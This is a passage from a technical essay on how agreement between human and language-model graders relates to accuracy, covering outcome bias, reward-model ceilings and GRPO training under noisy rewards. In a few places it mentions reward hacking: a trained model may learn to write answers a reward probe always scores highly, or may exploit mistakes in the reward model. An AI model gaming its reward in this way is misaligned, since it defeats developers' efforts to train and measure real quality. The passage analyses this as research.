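A score's correlation with quality reaches the ceiling only if $T$, the part of the score that graders share, reflects only the quality of the output. If all the graders also prefer long answers, that preference is part of $T$. It raises reliability, and therefore the ceiling, while the correlation with quality stays the same or falls. Measuring agreement more precisely does not reveal the gap between the ceiling and the actual correlation.

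### Graders who are not interchangeable

Some physicians in Forster and colleagues' study blamed the care far more often than others, so the physicians were clearly not interchangeable. When two graders have different values of $J$, their covariance is $\pi(1-\pi)J_1J_2$, so we can learn only the product $J_1J_2$ from their agreement. A product of 0.38 could come from two graders with a $J$ of 0.62 each, or from an excellent grader at 0.90 and a poor one at 0.42.

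A third grader on the same cases is enough to tell them apart. With $c_{12}$ as the covariance between graders 1 and 2, and so on,

$$\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}} = \pi(1-\pi)J_1^2$$

and the same calculation works for the other two. This still assumes that their mistakes are independent.

### Hard cases

Graders' mistakes are not independent if some cases are harder than others. HealthBench's physicians disagreed much more about weaker answers than about good ones, which suggests that difficulty varies a lot.

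Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, work out an extreme version of this. In their model, graders always agree on easy cases and flip coins on hard ones. If $e$ is the share of easy cases and two coin flips match with probability $q$, the agreement rate is $e + q(1-e)$. Chance agreement is $q$ as long as passes are equally common among easy and hard cases. Putting both into the formula for kappa gives

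$$\kappa = \frac{e + q(1-e) - q}{1-q} = e$$

so kappa estimates the share of easy cases.

This lowers the inferred accuracy. If passes and fails are equally common, agreement of 71% means that 42% of cases are easy and 58% are hard cases that each grader effectively decides by coin flip. A grader is right on all of the easy cases, assuming the agreed verdict is correct, and on half of the hard ones. Its accuracy is therefore 71%, compared with 82% if graders' mistakes were independent. The mistakes all fall on the same hard cases, so they coincide more often than independent mistakes would, and two matching mistakes count as agreement.

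More generally, if the graders are interchangeable, an agreement rate of 71% means their average accuracy is at most 82%. If a grader's accuracy on case $i$ is $a_i$ and the agreement rate is $A$, then $2A - 1$ is the average of $(2a_i - 1)^2$. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, and the gap grows as the values vary more. So for a given agreement rate, the more accuracy varies between cases, the lower the average accuracy must be.

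Discarding the cases on which graders disagree still leaves hard cases on which they agreed by chance. Suppose two graders agree on 900 of 1,000 cases, with a kappa of 0.8. If they guess on hard cases as if flipping fair coins, they agree on those cases as often as they disagree, so the 100 disagreements suggest about 100 more hard cases among the 900, or 11%. Allowing for random variation, Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the upper limit at 13.8% with 95% confidence. For that limit to fall to 5%, the graders could disagree on only 33 of the 1,000 cases, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

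Kappa can also be low when the cases that graders agree on contain little noise. If five people grade 1,000 cases and all agree on 660, kappa is about 0.64, which is lower than before, but at most 5% of the 660 are noise because five graders flipping coins would rarely all agree. Noise in the agreed cases matters when they are used as a test set. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimate that, on the 900 cases from two graders, two equally good systems could differ by as many as 35 correct answers through luck alone.

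Applied to HealthBench, the model would imply that 62% of all cases are coin flips and that about half of the agreement between physicians is due to chance. This is probably too pessimistic. Difficulty probably comes in degrees, as the two authors say themselves, and simulations they cite suggest that kappa understates the share of easy cases when one verdict dominates.

### Disagreement without error

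All of this assumes that every case has one right verdict, but two competent graders who value different things can give opposite verdicts without either being wrong.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two collections of human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, with three to five annotators per pair. Annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of pairs in one collection and 24% in the other, not counting pairs on which nobody felt strongly. The weighted kappas were 0.27 and 0.39, close to HealthBench's.

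Zhang and colleagues then labelled the causes of samples of the disagreements, allowing several causes per pair. Different tastes about length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one collection and 44% in the other. Unclear prompts with two valid readings contributed to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The labels are also judgments, and three of the researchers agreed on them with kappas just under 0.6. Even so, it would be wrong to treat all the disagreement in these data as error.

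Grading a decision is less a matter of taste than choosing between two chatbot answers, but it still depends on values. Suppose one physician would send a patient to the emergency department at a 2% risk of a heart attack, and another only at 5%. If both put the risk for the patient with chest tightness at 3%, they will grade "see a doctor tomorrow" differently, though neither has misjudged the facts. Now suppose 82% of physicians use the lower threshold, the rest use the higher one, and none of them makes mistakes. Two physicians chosen at random would agree on about 70% of such patients. They would agree just as often if they all used the same threshold and each independently made mistakes on 18% of cases.

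If the physicians graded the same cases again, those who disagreed because of their values would repeat their verdicts, while those who had made mistakes would often change them. HealthBench's physicians did not regrade cases, but the differences in their overall leniency were too small to explain much of the disagreement. Differences in values that affect only some criteria, such as those about emergency referrals, could explain more.

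A rubric can settle such differences in values by setting a threshold, such as a 2% risk. One verdict is then correct under the rubric, but a patient with different values may reasonably want another decision.

### Graders who know the outcome

Graders also aren't independent when they share information that sways their verdicts but doesn't affect the quality of the decision. The best-studied example is the decision's outcome. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) distinguishes outcome bias, which changes how good the decision seems, from hindsight bias, which makes people think the outcome was likely all along.

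Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published the classic experiments on outcome bias in 1988. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) describes the first, in which 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. The cases varied in who made the decision and whether it turned out well. Students rated decisions higher when they had succeeded, although they indicated that outcomes should not affect their judgment. The effect across all cases was 0.90 standard deviations, but with so few students the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 0.37 to 1.42. Some students also remembered the rating they had given the other version of a case and repeated it.

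Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of one case. In one case, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. He or his physician decides to go ahead. Participants rated this decision on a scale from −3 to 3, giving it an average of 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed.

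The ratings depended only slightly on who made the decision, so there was almost nothing about the decision for raters to agree on except a single overall level. Yet based on the reported effect size, the outcome accounted for about 18% of the variance in their ratings. If half of a set of such cases were successes and half were failures, and raters always learned the outcome, their ratings would have a reliability of 0.18 even if the decisions were all equally good.

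Most participants did not consider this a mistake. When asked whether they should take the outcome into account, they answered above 4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. They may have defined a good decision differently. But the 44 people who said the outcome should not count still rated decisions at 1.71 when they succeeded and 0.96 when they failed, so telling graders to ignore the outcome would probably not be enough.

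Knowing the outcome also affects experts' grades. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners graded diagnostic decisions in six ambiguous cases, which differed only in a final sentence about how the patient fared. The average grade was 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 or below is insufficient. Even so, most of the supervisors' comments were about the trainee's process.

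*Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome* tested 191 physicians, mostly from emergency medicine, on four cases, with some versions leaving out the outcome. In three of the cases, the physicians rated the care lower when the outcome was bad than when it was good or not given. The outcome made no difference in the fourth case, which was designed to show excellent care. This suggests that outcome bias is strongest when the quality of the decision is debatable, which is also when graders disagree most.

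Knowing the outcome can make graders agree more while their grades become less valid. Here is an invented example in which half the decisions are good, half the outcomes are good, and the two are unrelated.

| | Graders who don't know the outcome | Graders who do |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a good decision that turned out well | 75% | 90% |
| Pass a good decision that turned out badly | 75% | 50% |
| Pass a bad decision that turned out well | 25% | 50% |
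| Pass a bad decision that turned out badly | 25% | 10% |
| Agreement rate | 62.5% | 66% |
| Kappa | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Accuracy inferred from agreement | 75% | 78% |
| Actual accuracy | 75% | 70% |

Graders who know the outcome pay less attention to the decision and more to the result. Since they all know the same result, their verdicts match more often, and someone who looked only at agreement would wrongly conclude that knowing the outcome had improved the grading. Real outcomes carry some information about the decision, so the loss of accuracy would be smaller in practice. Developers can avoid the problem by hiding the outcome from graders, though this takes some care with medical records and AI agent logs, which often include what happened after the decision.

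### Language models as graders

Language models can show a much stronger outcome bias than people. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence*, tested models on pairs of clinical cases with different wording. They had GPT-4 play 500 clinicians with different specialties and experience levels, and showed each one both versions, according to Petrova (2025) in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*. GPT-4 rated the same emergency treatment as inappropriate in 85% of responses when the patient died and in none when the patient recovered. Wang and Redelmeier call this hindsight bias, but it is outcome bias in the sense above because the model judged the treatment, not its likely result.

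Because the treatment was identical every time, these simulated clinicians' verdicts contained no information about its quality. Their agreement would still make them look like excellent graders. Suppose half the patients in a set of such cases die. If only the outcome linked their verdicts, two of the clinicians would agree on every patient who recovers and on 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of those who die. Overall, they would agree on 87% of patients, with a kappa of 0.74, about twice that of HealthBench's physicians. The formula for symmetric errors would put their accuracy at 93%.

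GPT-4 is an old model, and this was one treatment. Newer but less direct evidence suggests that the problem persists. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models score how AI agents went about writing software tests, then compared the scores with a later result that the graders never saw. When the graders were told the final verdict on the agent's work, their scores separated good runs from bad ones better, by 0.103. This figure is apparently in AUC, the probability that a grader scores a randomly chosen good run above a bad one. The graders may not have judged the process any better, since the verdict itself helps to predict the later result.

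*Lessons from Luck* (2026) tested whether models learn the wrong lesson from chance results, a problem related to grading. Models wrote down lessons from one decision and used them in the next. In an exploratory analysis, luck in the first decision affected the next one for six of eleven current models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max. For the other five, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, any effect was below the researchers' threshold. Outcome bias may therefore depend on the model, so a developer would have to test the particular grader, for instance by giving it the same decision with opposite outcomes.

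Good prose is another cue that graders may share. *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (Atkinson, 2026) compared AI systems that recommended which of 800 university students needed help, and measured their accuracy against a fixed rule. The least accurate system matched the rule in 56% of cases on average, and the next in 65%. Yet a language-model grader gave the least accurate system a score of 0.82 and the next 0.74. Atkinson attributes this to the least accurate system's better-formatted answers. The grader scored the three other systems it graded higher than both.

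This is weak evidence that model graders reward style over judgment. It comes from one task and one kind of grader, and Atkinson works for the company behind one of the competing systems. Some of the figures also contradict each other. At one point in the semester, one system reportedly matched the rule for 89.8% of students. But it also reportedly recommended help for 44 percentage points more students than the rule did, so it could have matched the rule for at most 56%. The rule also uses each student's final result, which could not have been available to any of the systems, so a grader that disagreed with the rule may sometimes have been right about the decision.

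## How accurate a reward model trained on disputed grades can be

A reward model can be more accurate than the graders it learned from, because their random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of grades. Mistakes that the graders share don't cancel out, so they limit the model's accuracy against true quality. The number of grades also limits how much the model can learn. If developers test the model against one grader's verdicts, that grader's mistakes limit its measured score, even if the model is always right.

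### Why agreement between graders is not the upper limit

Many researchers have claimed that a model cannot do better than the level at which people agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, found six papers on language processing that assert this without citing a source, and a professional search service could not find a source either. In one of the six, Resnik and Lin call agreement the upper limit on "our ability to measure automated performance", which is a claim about tests rather than models.

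Even as a claim about tests, it is wrong. Graders who are each right about 82% of the time and make independent mistakes agree on only about 71% of cases. A perfect model matches a grader whenever that grader is right, so it would match 82% of the time. More generally, if a model has accuracy $q$, the grader has accuracy $a$ and their mistakes are independent, they match at the rate

$$m = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

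| Model's accuracy against true quality | How often it matches one grader |
|---|---|
| 82% | 71% |
| 90% | 76% |
| 95% | 79% |
| 100% | 82% |

A model that matches a grader 71% of the time is only as accurate as another grader. If its developers thought this was the limit and stopped there, 18% of its verdicts would still be wrong. The test is also insensitive, since correcting all of those verdicts raises the score in the table by only 11 points.

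A model can't score above 82% by learning the graders' mistakes either. If the graders are interchangeable, a model scores best by giving the verdict that most graders would give on each case. Suppose a share $p_i$ of graders would pass case $i$. The majority verdict then matches a randomly chosen grader with probability $p_i$ or $1-p_i$, whichever is larger. Averaged over all cases, this is at most the accuracy that the earlier formula gives for graders with the same agreement rate, so the ceiling is again 82%. We can't tell from a score of 82% whether a model is always correct or has copied every mistake that most graders make.

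Real systems have scored above the agreement between annotators. Boguslav and Cohen found 20 such systems in six papers, with a median score of 0.84 where the median agreement was 0.75. In one competition on clinical notes, several systems scored above the annotators' agreement with each other, and a few also scored above the annotators' agreement with the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

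This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the papers compare a system's F1 with the annotators' kappa. F1 is not corrected for chance, so it can be higher than kappa even if the system is no better than the annotators. The two are equal only when chance agreement is close to zero, for example when annotators mark phrases in a long text. Boguslav and Cohen argue that the results are not noise, since scores and agreement rise together, with a correlation of 0.81. But this would also happen if tasks that are easy for people are easy for machines.

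Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the problem by using the same measure for both comparisons. They simulated two annotators who gave yes-or-no labels to cases with a single numerical feature. The higher its value, the more likely each annotator was to say yes. Each annotator labelled 500 training cases, and both labelled the same 100 test cases. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the 1,000 training labels.

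Over 100 repetitions, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67 (kappa about 0.35), while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58 (kappa about 0.16). The model did better because it always gave the more likely verdict, while the annotators sometimes didn't. The highest kappa a model can reach against the annotators is the square root of their kappa with each other, which is √0.16 = 0.40. The model fell slightly short of this because some of the simulated cases were much harder than others.

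In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the task more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, varied their consistency, and hid from the model a second feature that the annotators used. They also tried models that chose their verdicts at random according to the predicted probabilities. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Seven of the eight exceptions involved models with random verdicts. In the other, the hidden feature mattered a lot and the annotators were very consistent. The model still beat the annotators' agreement when they had a kappa of 0.61, slightly different thresholds and a hidden feature of moderate importance.

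The model's lead grew when the two annotators used different thresholds, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each of them than they were to each other. Closer agreement does not make the compromise right. A reward model that learned from the two physicians with thresholds of 2% and 5% for a heart attack would set its own threshold somewhere in between. It would match each physician better than they match each other, but it would apply a standard that neither holds.

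### Bounding accuracy without an answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows how to compare a model's accuracy with the average grader's using only human verdicts, which is useful because nobody knows the true quality of most decisions. It derives an upper bound on the average grader's accuracy and a lower bound on the model's. If the model's lower bound is above the grader's upper bound, the model must be more accurate.

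The bound for graders starts from the fact that two graders agree whenever both are right. Agreement is therefore at least as common as both being right. Xu and colleagues then assume that graders' successes are positively correlated, meaning that if one grader is right on a case, another is at least as likely to be right on it as usual. For graders $i$ and $j$ with accuracies $a_i$ and $a_j$, this gives

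$$A_{ij} \;\ge\; P(\text{both right}) \;\ge\; a_i a_j$$

Averaging over all pairs of graders shows that their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average agreement. Strictly, the average must include each grader's 100% agreement with themselves, which makes the bound loose when there are few graders. For two graders who agree on 71% of cases, the strict bound is 92%. Leaving out the self-pairs gives √0.71 ≈ 84%, close to the 82% from the accuracy formula. Unlike the accuracy formula, the square root also works when there are more than two possible verdicts.

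Xu and colleagues prove that the model is right at least as often as it matches the graders' pooled verdict, such as a majority vote. They assume that when the pooled verdict is wrong, the model is at least as likely to be right as to give any particular wrong verdict. If there are only two possible verdicts, the model must be right in at least half of those cases.

Xu and colleagues found that their assumptions held in a test on 100 images of coloured shapes, where ten online workers had to name the most common colour or shape. When the workers' pooled answer about shapes was wrong, a weak model was right 58% of the time and a stronger one 89%. But these models had learned from other generated images, not from the workers' answers, so they could not have learned the workers' mistakes.

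The assumption is much riskier for a reward model, because it learns from graders' verdicts. If most graders wrongly pass well-written replies that overlook a warning sign, a model trained on those graders' verdicts will probably make the same mistake. Its agreement with the majority would then overstate its accuracy.

The same problem affects the paper's main application. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average annotator's accuracy could be at most about 90%, and a model called SemBERT matched the pooled labels 91.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues conclude with over 99.9% confidence that SemBERT was better than the average annotator. However, that confidence figure accounts only for sampling error. The task had no answer key, so nobody could check whether the model shared the annotators' mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of reliable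 labels to check the assumptions wherever possible.

### Why random errors average out and shared errors do not

A reward model learns to predict the average grade that outputs of a certain kind receive. Suppose graders pass 91% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, one pair of rates consistent with HealthBench's figures, and make their mistakes at random. With enough grades, the model will predict 0.91 for good outputs and 0.30 for bad ones. The correct values are 1 and 0, but every good output still scores higher than every bad one. GRPO uses only the differences between scores within a group and divides them by the spread of those scores, so the narrower gap does no harm.

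Random error increases the number of grades needed. It multiplies the difference in average grade between good and bad outputs by $J$ and leaves the variance of the grades about the same. The model therefore needs about $1/J^2$ times as many grades to detect the same feature of a good output equally reliably. For these graders, $J^2$ is about equal to their kappa of 0.38, so the model needs about 2.6 times as many grades as it would from perfect graders.

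No number of grades removes an error that graders share. Take again the chest-pain replies that ask about pain at rest but forget breathlessness, and suppose graders wrongly pass 80% of them. The model will learn that such replies deserve about 0.80, and more grades will only make it more certain of this. Testing it against the same graders does not reveal the problem:

| On these replies | Matches one grader | Matches the right verdict |
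|---|---|---|
| Model that learned the graders' habit | 80% | 0% |
| Perfect model | 20% | 100% |

A developer who chose between the two models by their test scores would choose the one that is always wrong.

In 2008, many researchers considered data good enough for machine learning if the annotators' kappa was at least 0.8. *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) used simulated data to show that a model can tolerate much lower agreement, such as a kappa of 0.4, if the disagreement looks like random noise. But if annotators make mistakes in a pattern, then even at a kappa of 0.8 the model can learn that pattern along with the real one, and its test score will make it look better than it is.

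### How much a model learns from noisy grades

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) tested how random error affects reward models by swapping the labels on a random 30% of the training pairs. Each pair contained two answers, and the label recorded which one the annotator preferred. The tests used four public datasets and four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The reward models kept 79 to 95% of their peak accuracy, and in most cases over 90%.

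These percentages make the models look more robust than they were, because guessing gets half the pairs right. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 93% of it means an accuracy of 65%, which is a loss of a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. Keeping 79% would mean an accuracy of 55% and a loss of three quarters of that advantage.

Still, the reward models tolerated a lot of noise. The original labels already contained mistakes, and if 82% of them were right, only 63% were right after the swaps. Shen and colleagues attribute this robustness to the reward models' confidence, which moved towards 0.5 as the noise increased. If annotators prefer one answer 90% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels lowers this to 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66%. The model's confidence in that answer falls, but it still scores that answer higher.

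More recent work asks how much a given number of noisy grades can improve the answers themselves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat training as a selection problem, in which the reward model picks the best of many answers whose true quality follows a bell curve. The best of $n$ such answers exceeds the average by roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations, which grows very slowly with $n$. The reward model can only tell answers apart if the grades contain information about them. From this, Aouad and colleagues prove that the improvement grows like

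$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of graded comparisons and $K$ measures how far training may move the model from its starting point. With few comparisons, allowing a larger $K$ brings no further real improvement, and the model may start to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

The test of the formula used up to 300,000 comparisons. Scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its preferences, and each then chose the best of up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With exact labels, the formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the improvement. It still explained about 95% when the labels were random, with mistakes more likely between answers close in quality, and 33.6% of them differed from the exact labels.

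According to this formula, more grades have sharply diminishing returns. If the improvement were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. Random error would then also have little effect. If a kappa of 0.38 makes 300,000 grades only as useful as about 115,000, the improvement falls by about 4%. This estimate combines two rough approximations and should not be taken too literally, but it suggests that random error in a reward model's training data is a small problem for developers with plenty of grades.

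The experiment can't provide evidence about errors that graders share, because the 70-billion-parameter model's preferences were correct by definition. Human graders also have habits that random swaps don't reproduce. Both studies therefore give a best case for how accurate a reward model can be when graders disagree.

Additional training data also brings diminishing returns when a reward model learns individual criteria. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained small reward models to predict whether GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, would mark a criterion as met. Their method, a probe, fits a simple classifier to a language model's internal activations without changing the language model. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.767 against GPT-4o when trained on 50 science questions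 (about 750 verdicts), and 0.834 when trained on 1,000 questions.

A probe can match GPT-4o better than physicians match each other because it only has to imitate one grader, whose mistakes are probably consistent. The probe's macro-F1 therefore does not show how accurate it is. In an audit of similar labels on another dataset, a member of the research team agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria, weighted by importance. Most disagreements were about softer criteria such as completeness and clarity.

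### What HealthBench's model grader shows

Arora and colleagues report that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's routine grader, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians' verdicts. The physicians' macro-F1 against each other is about 0.68 to 0.69, so on HealthBench's fixed set of answers, GPT-4.1 agrees with a physician slightly more than another physician does. This is a reasonable argument for using it, given how many verdicts a benchmark needs.

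If the physicians' mistakes are independent, a perfect grader would have a macro-F1 between 0.76 and 0.81 against a single physician, depending on how many outputs are truly good. GPT-4.1's score of 0.709 is well below that range, so a better grader may be possible.

GPT-4.1's score also doesn't establish that it is as accurate as a physician. If its mistakes were independent of the physicians' mistakes, it would be slightly more accurate. Its macro-F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42, so its verdicts would correlate with the right ones at 0.42/0.62 ≈ 0.68, compared with 0.62 for a physician. But it could reach the same score by sharing the physicians' mistakes, for instance by passing confident answers that omit a warning, and then it could be less accurate than they are. Finding out which is true would require a set of cases with carefully established verdicts.

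Like the physicians' agreement, the score includes credit for knowing which criteria are easy to meet, and that knowledge does not help rank several answers to the same patient.

### Why an accurate reward model can train badly

Xie and colleagues also used their reward models in training. Each run used GRPO to train the same 4-billion-parameter model to answer science questions, with four answers per question. Only the source of the reward differed between runs. In one run, the reward came from an 8-billion-parameter grader that wrote out its verdicts, rather than from a probe. GPT-4o then scored each trained model's answers to 100 new questions. The model scored 0.232 before training.

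| Source of the reward | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Score of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The reward model that was most accurate on fixed answers produced the worst trained model. The grader with written verdicts produced a better one, although its macro-F1 of 0.609 was far lower. Each row is a single training run, so small differences in the last column may be due to luck. The gap between the 1.7-billion and 8-billion probes is larger, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, but these intervals only reflect the choice of test questions, not how results might vary between runs with the same probe. The 1.7-billion probe that supplied the reward was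 also trained on fewer verdicts than the one in the accuracy test.

Xie and colleagues found a likely explanation when they examined the rewards for eight groups of answers per reward model from late in training. In every sampled group, the 8-billion-parameter probe gave all four answers nearly the same reward. The rewards from the 1.7-billion-parameter probe and the grader with written verdicts varied more within each group.

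Nearly equal rewards may harm training, because GRPO in its usual form divides each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation. Suppose four answers get rewards of 0.981, 0.983, 0.984 and 0.988. The last is only 0.004 above the average but has an advantage of +1.57. In the chest-pain example, the best reply was 0.2 above the average and had an advantage of +1.41. Training would respond just as strongly to differences of a few thousandths, which may be only noise.

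Eight groups of answers from one point in training are too few to tell whether the 8-billion probe failed to discriminate between answers from the start. The model that wrote them had already trained on the probe's rewards for 800 steps. It may have learned to write answers that the probe always scores highly, even though GPT-4o gave the model only 0.506 on the test questions.

In either case, the accuracy test could not have revealed the problem. For each question, it paired a reference answer from the original dataset with an answer from a different language model. Such pairs are often easy to tell apart, while four answers from the same model tend to be similar. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe's macro-F1 also fell from 0.835 to 0.741 when Xie and colleagues added answers from two other language models. A more useful test would take several answers to each prompt from the model in training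 and check whether the reward model ranks them as careful graders do.

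## What random grading error does to reinforcement learning

When a grader scores every answer during training, its wrong verdicts affect the model's updates. If the mistakes are random, the updates should still point in the right direction on average, as long as the grader passes good answers more often than bad ones. In theory, training then takes longer but reaches the same result. In experiments, the updates mostly do point in the right direction, but noisy training usually produces a worse model in the time available. How much worse depends on the model and on whether the mistakes follow a pattern it can learn.

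### How the share of bad answers changes

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how GRPO behaves when the grader makes random mistakes. For each prompt, they treat every answer as either good or bad and track $p$, the share of the model's answers that are bad. The false-pass rate is the share of bad answers the grader passes, and the false-fail rate is the share of good answers it fails. Youden's index, $J$, is 1 minus the sum of these two rates.

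A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, so the average rewards of good and bad answers differ by $J$. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation $\sigma$, which makes the gap in expected advantage

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that the grader passes. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are bad, and the grader passes 91% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, as HealthBench's physicians may do. $J$ is then about 0.62, the grader passes about 60% of all answers, and $\sigma$ is 0.49. The gap is 0.62/0.49 ≈ 1.26, compared with 1/0.5 = 2 for a perfect grader.

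The update acts on the log-odds of a bad answer, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A sampled bad answer with advantage $A$ moves the log-odds by an amount proportional to $(1-p)A$, and a good one by an amount proportional to $-pA$. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives an average change proportional to $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ itself by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so with a learning rate of $\eta$,

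$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right-hand side except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether the share of bad answers rises or falls. If $J$ is above zero, the share falls towards zero. If $J$ is zero, it drifts at random. If $J$ is below zero, bad answers come to dominate. Rad and colleagues summarise the case above zero as "rate, not fate", because noise then changes the speed of learning but not where it ends.

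They put the slowdown at roughly $1/J$, so a grader with a $J$ of 0.5 needs about twice as many training steps as a perfect one. A $J$ of 0.62 would need about 1.6 times as many. But this rule leaves out $\sigma$, which also depends on the noise. With $\sigma$ included, the equation gives the following slowdowns for the grader in the example:

| Share of answers that are bad | Slowdown compared with a perfect grader |
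|---|---|
| 90% | 2.6 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.9 times |
| 1% | 4.8 times |

The last few bad answers are the hardest to remove. A perfect grader fails only the bad answers, so each one stands out from its group. The noisy grader also fails 9% of the good answers. Once only 1% of answers are bad, more than nine in ten of the answers it fails are good.

Noise does affect where training ends if developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, as they commonly do. Training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. A lower $J$ weakens that pull and leaves a larger share of bad answers, even after unlimited training. If the model never writes a good answer to a prompt, GRPO has none to reinforce, however accurate the grader is.

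### The experiment on computer code

Rad and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the correct verdicts, which the researchers flipped at random at chosen rates. Training ran for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight answers and no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 separate test problems. The table gives averages over five runs.

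| J | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction is right in every row. The noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment does not show that noisy training eventually catches up. Rad and colleagues take no position on where those runs would have ended. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ was surprisingly large, given that runs with $J = 0.3$ gained at most 3.2 points over the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suspect that the failing model wrote overlong answers, which the software cut off and scored as zero, adding more false fails.

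False passes did more harm than false fails at the same $J$, which the equation explains. When 87% of answers are bad, a grader with a 70% false-pass rate passes most of them, so rewards vary a lot for reasons unrelated to quality. The gap in advantage is 0.68, compared with 1.56 for the grader that only makes false fails. Rad and colleagues instead cite their result for the late stages of training, but that result implies the opposite, since learning finishes faster when there are no false fails.

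The equation fits other results less well. It predicts about the same starting speed for the grader with a $J$ of 0.7 as for the one with only false fails, yet training with the first produced almost twice the gain. This may be because the equation assumes very large groups. A grader that fails 70% of good answers passes only about 4% of all answers at the start. If every problem were equally hard, about 73% of groups of eight would contain no pass, and the model would learn nothing from them.

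### Training on wrong answer keys

The main evidence that noise does serious damage comes from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). An earlier study by Shao and colleagues trained a model on answers to mathematics problems that were supposedly all incorrect. On MATH-500, a common test, the model scored within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the "incorrect" answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had missed that two answers meant the same thing.

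Zhu and Kang then checked the whole dataset with two language models, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, and inspected samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems with answers that were actually wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on these with GRPO, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. The average loss across the benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%.

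They found a similar loss with human mistakes. In a dataset of database queries, they corrected 372 of 600 reference answers. Five models trained on the original answers were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

This undermines the earlier claim about wrong labels, but not the results of Rad and colleagues, who flipped a known share of the unit tests' verdicts. The theory also doesn't predict that a model can learn from an answer key that is always wrong. Such a key never passes a correct answer, so its $J$ cannot be above zero.

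On a single mislabelled question, $J$ is negative if the model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, and zero if it never does. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call the label active in the first case and inactive in the second. Inactive labels waste training data but don't mislead the model. When Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 800 problems, its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.5 with 10% inactive labels and 36.1 with 50%.

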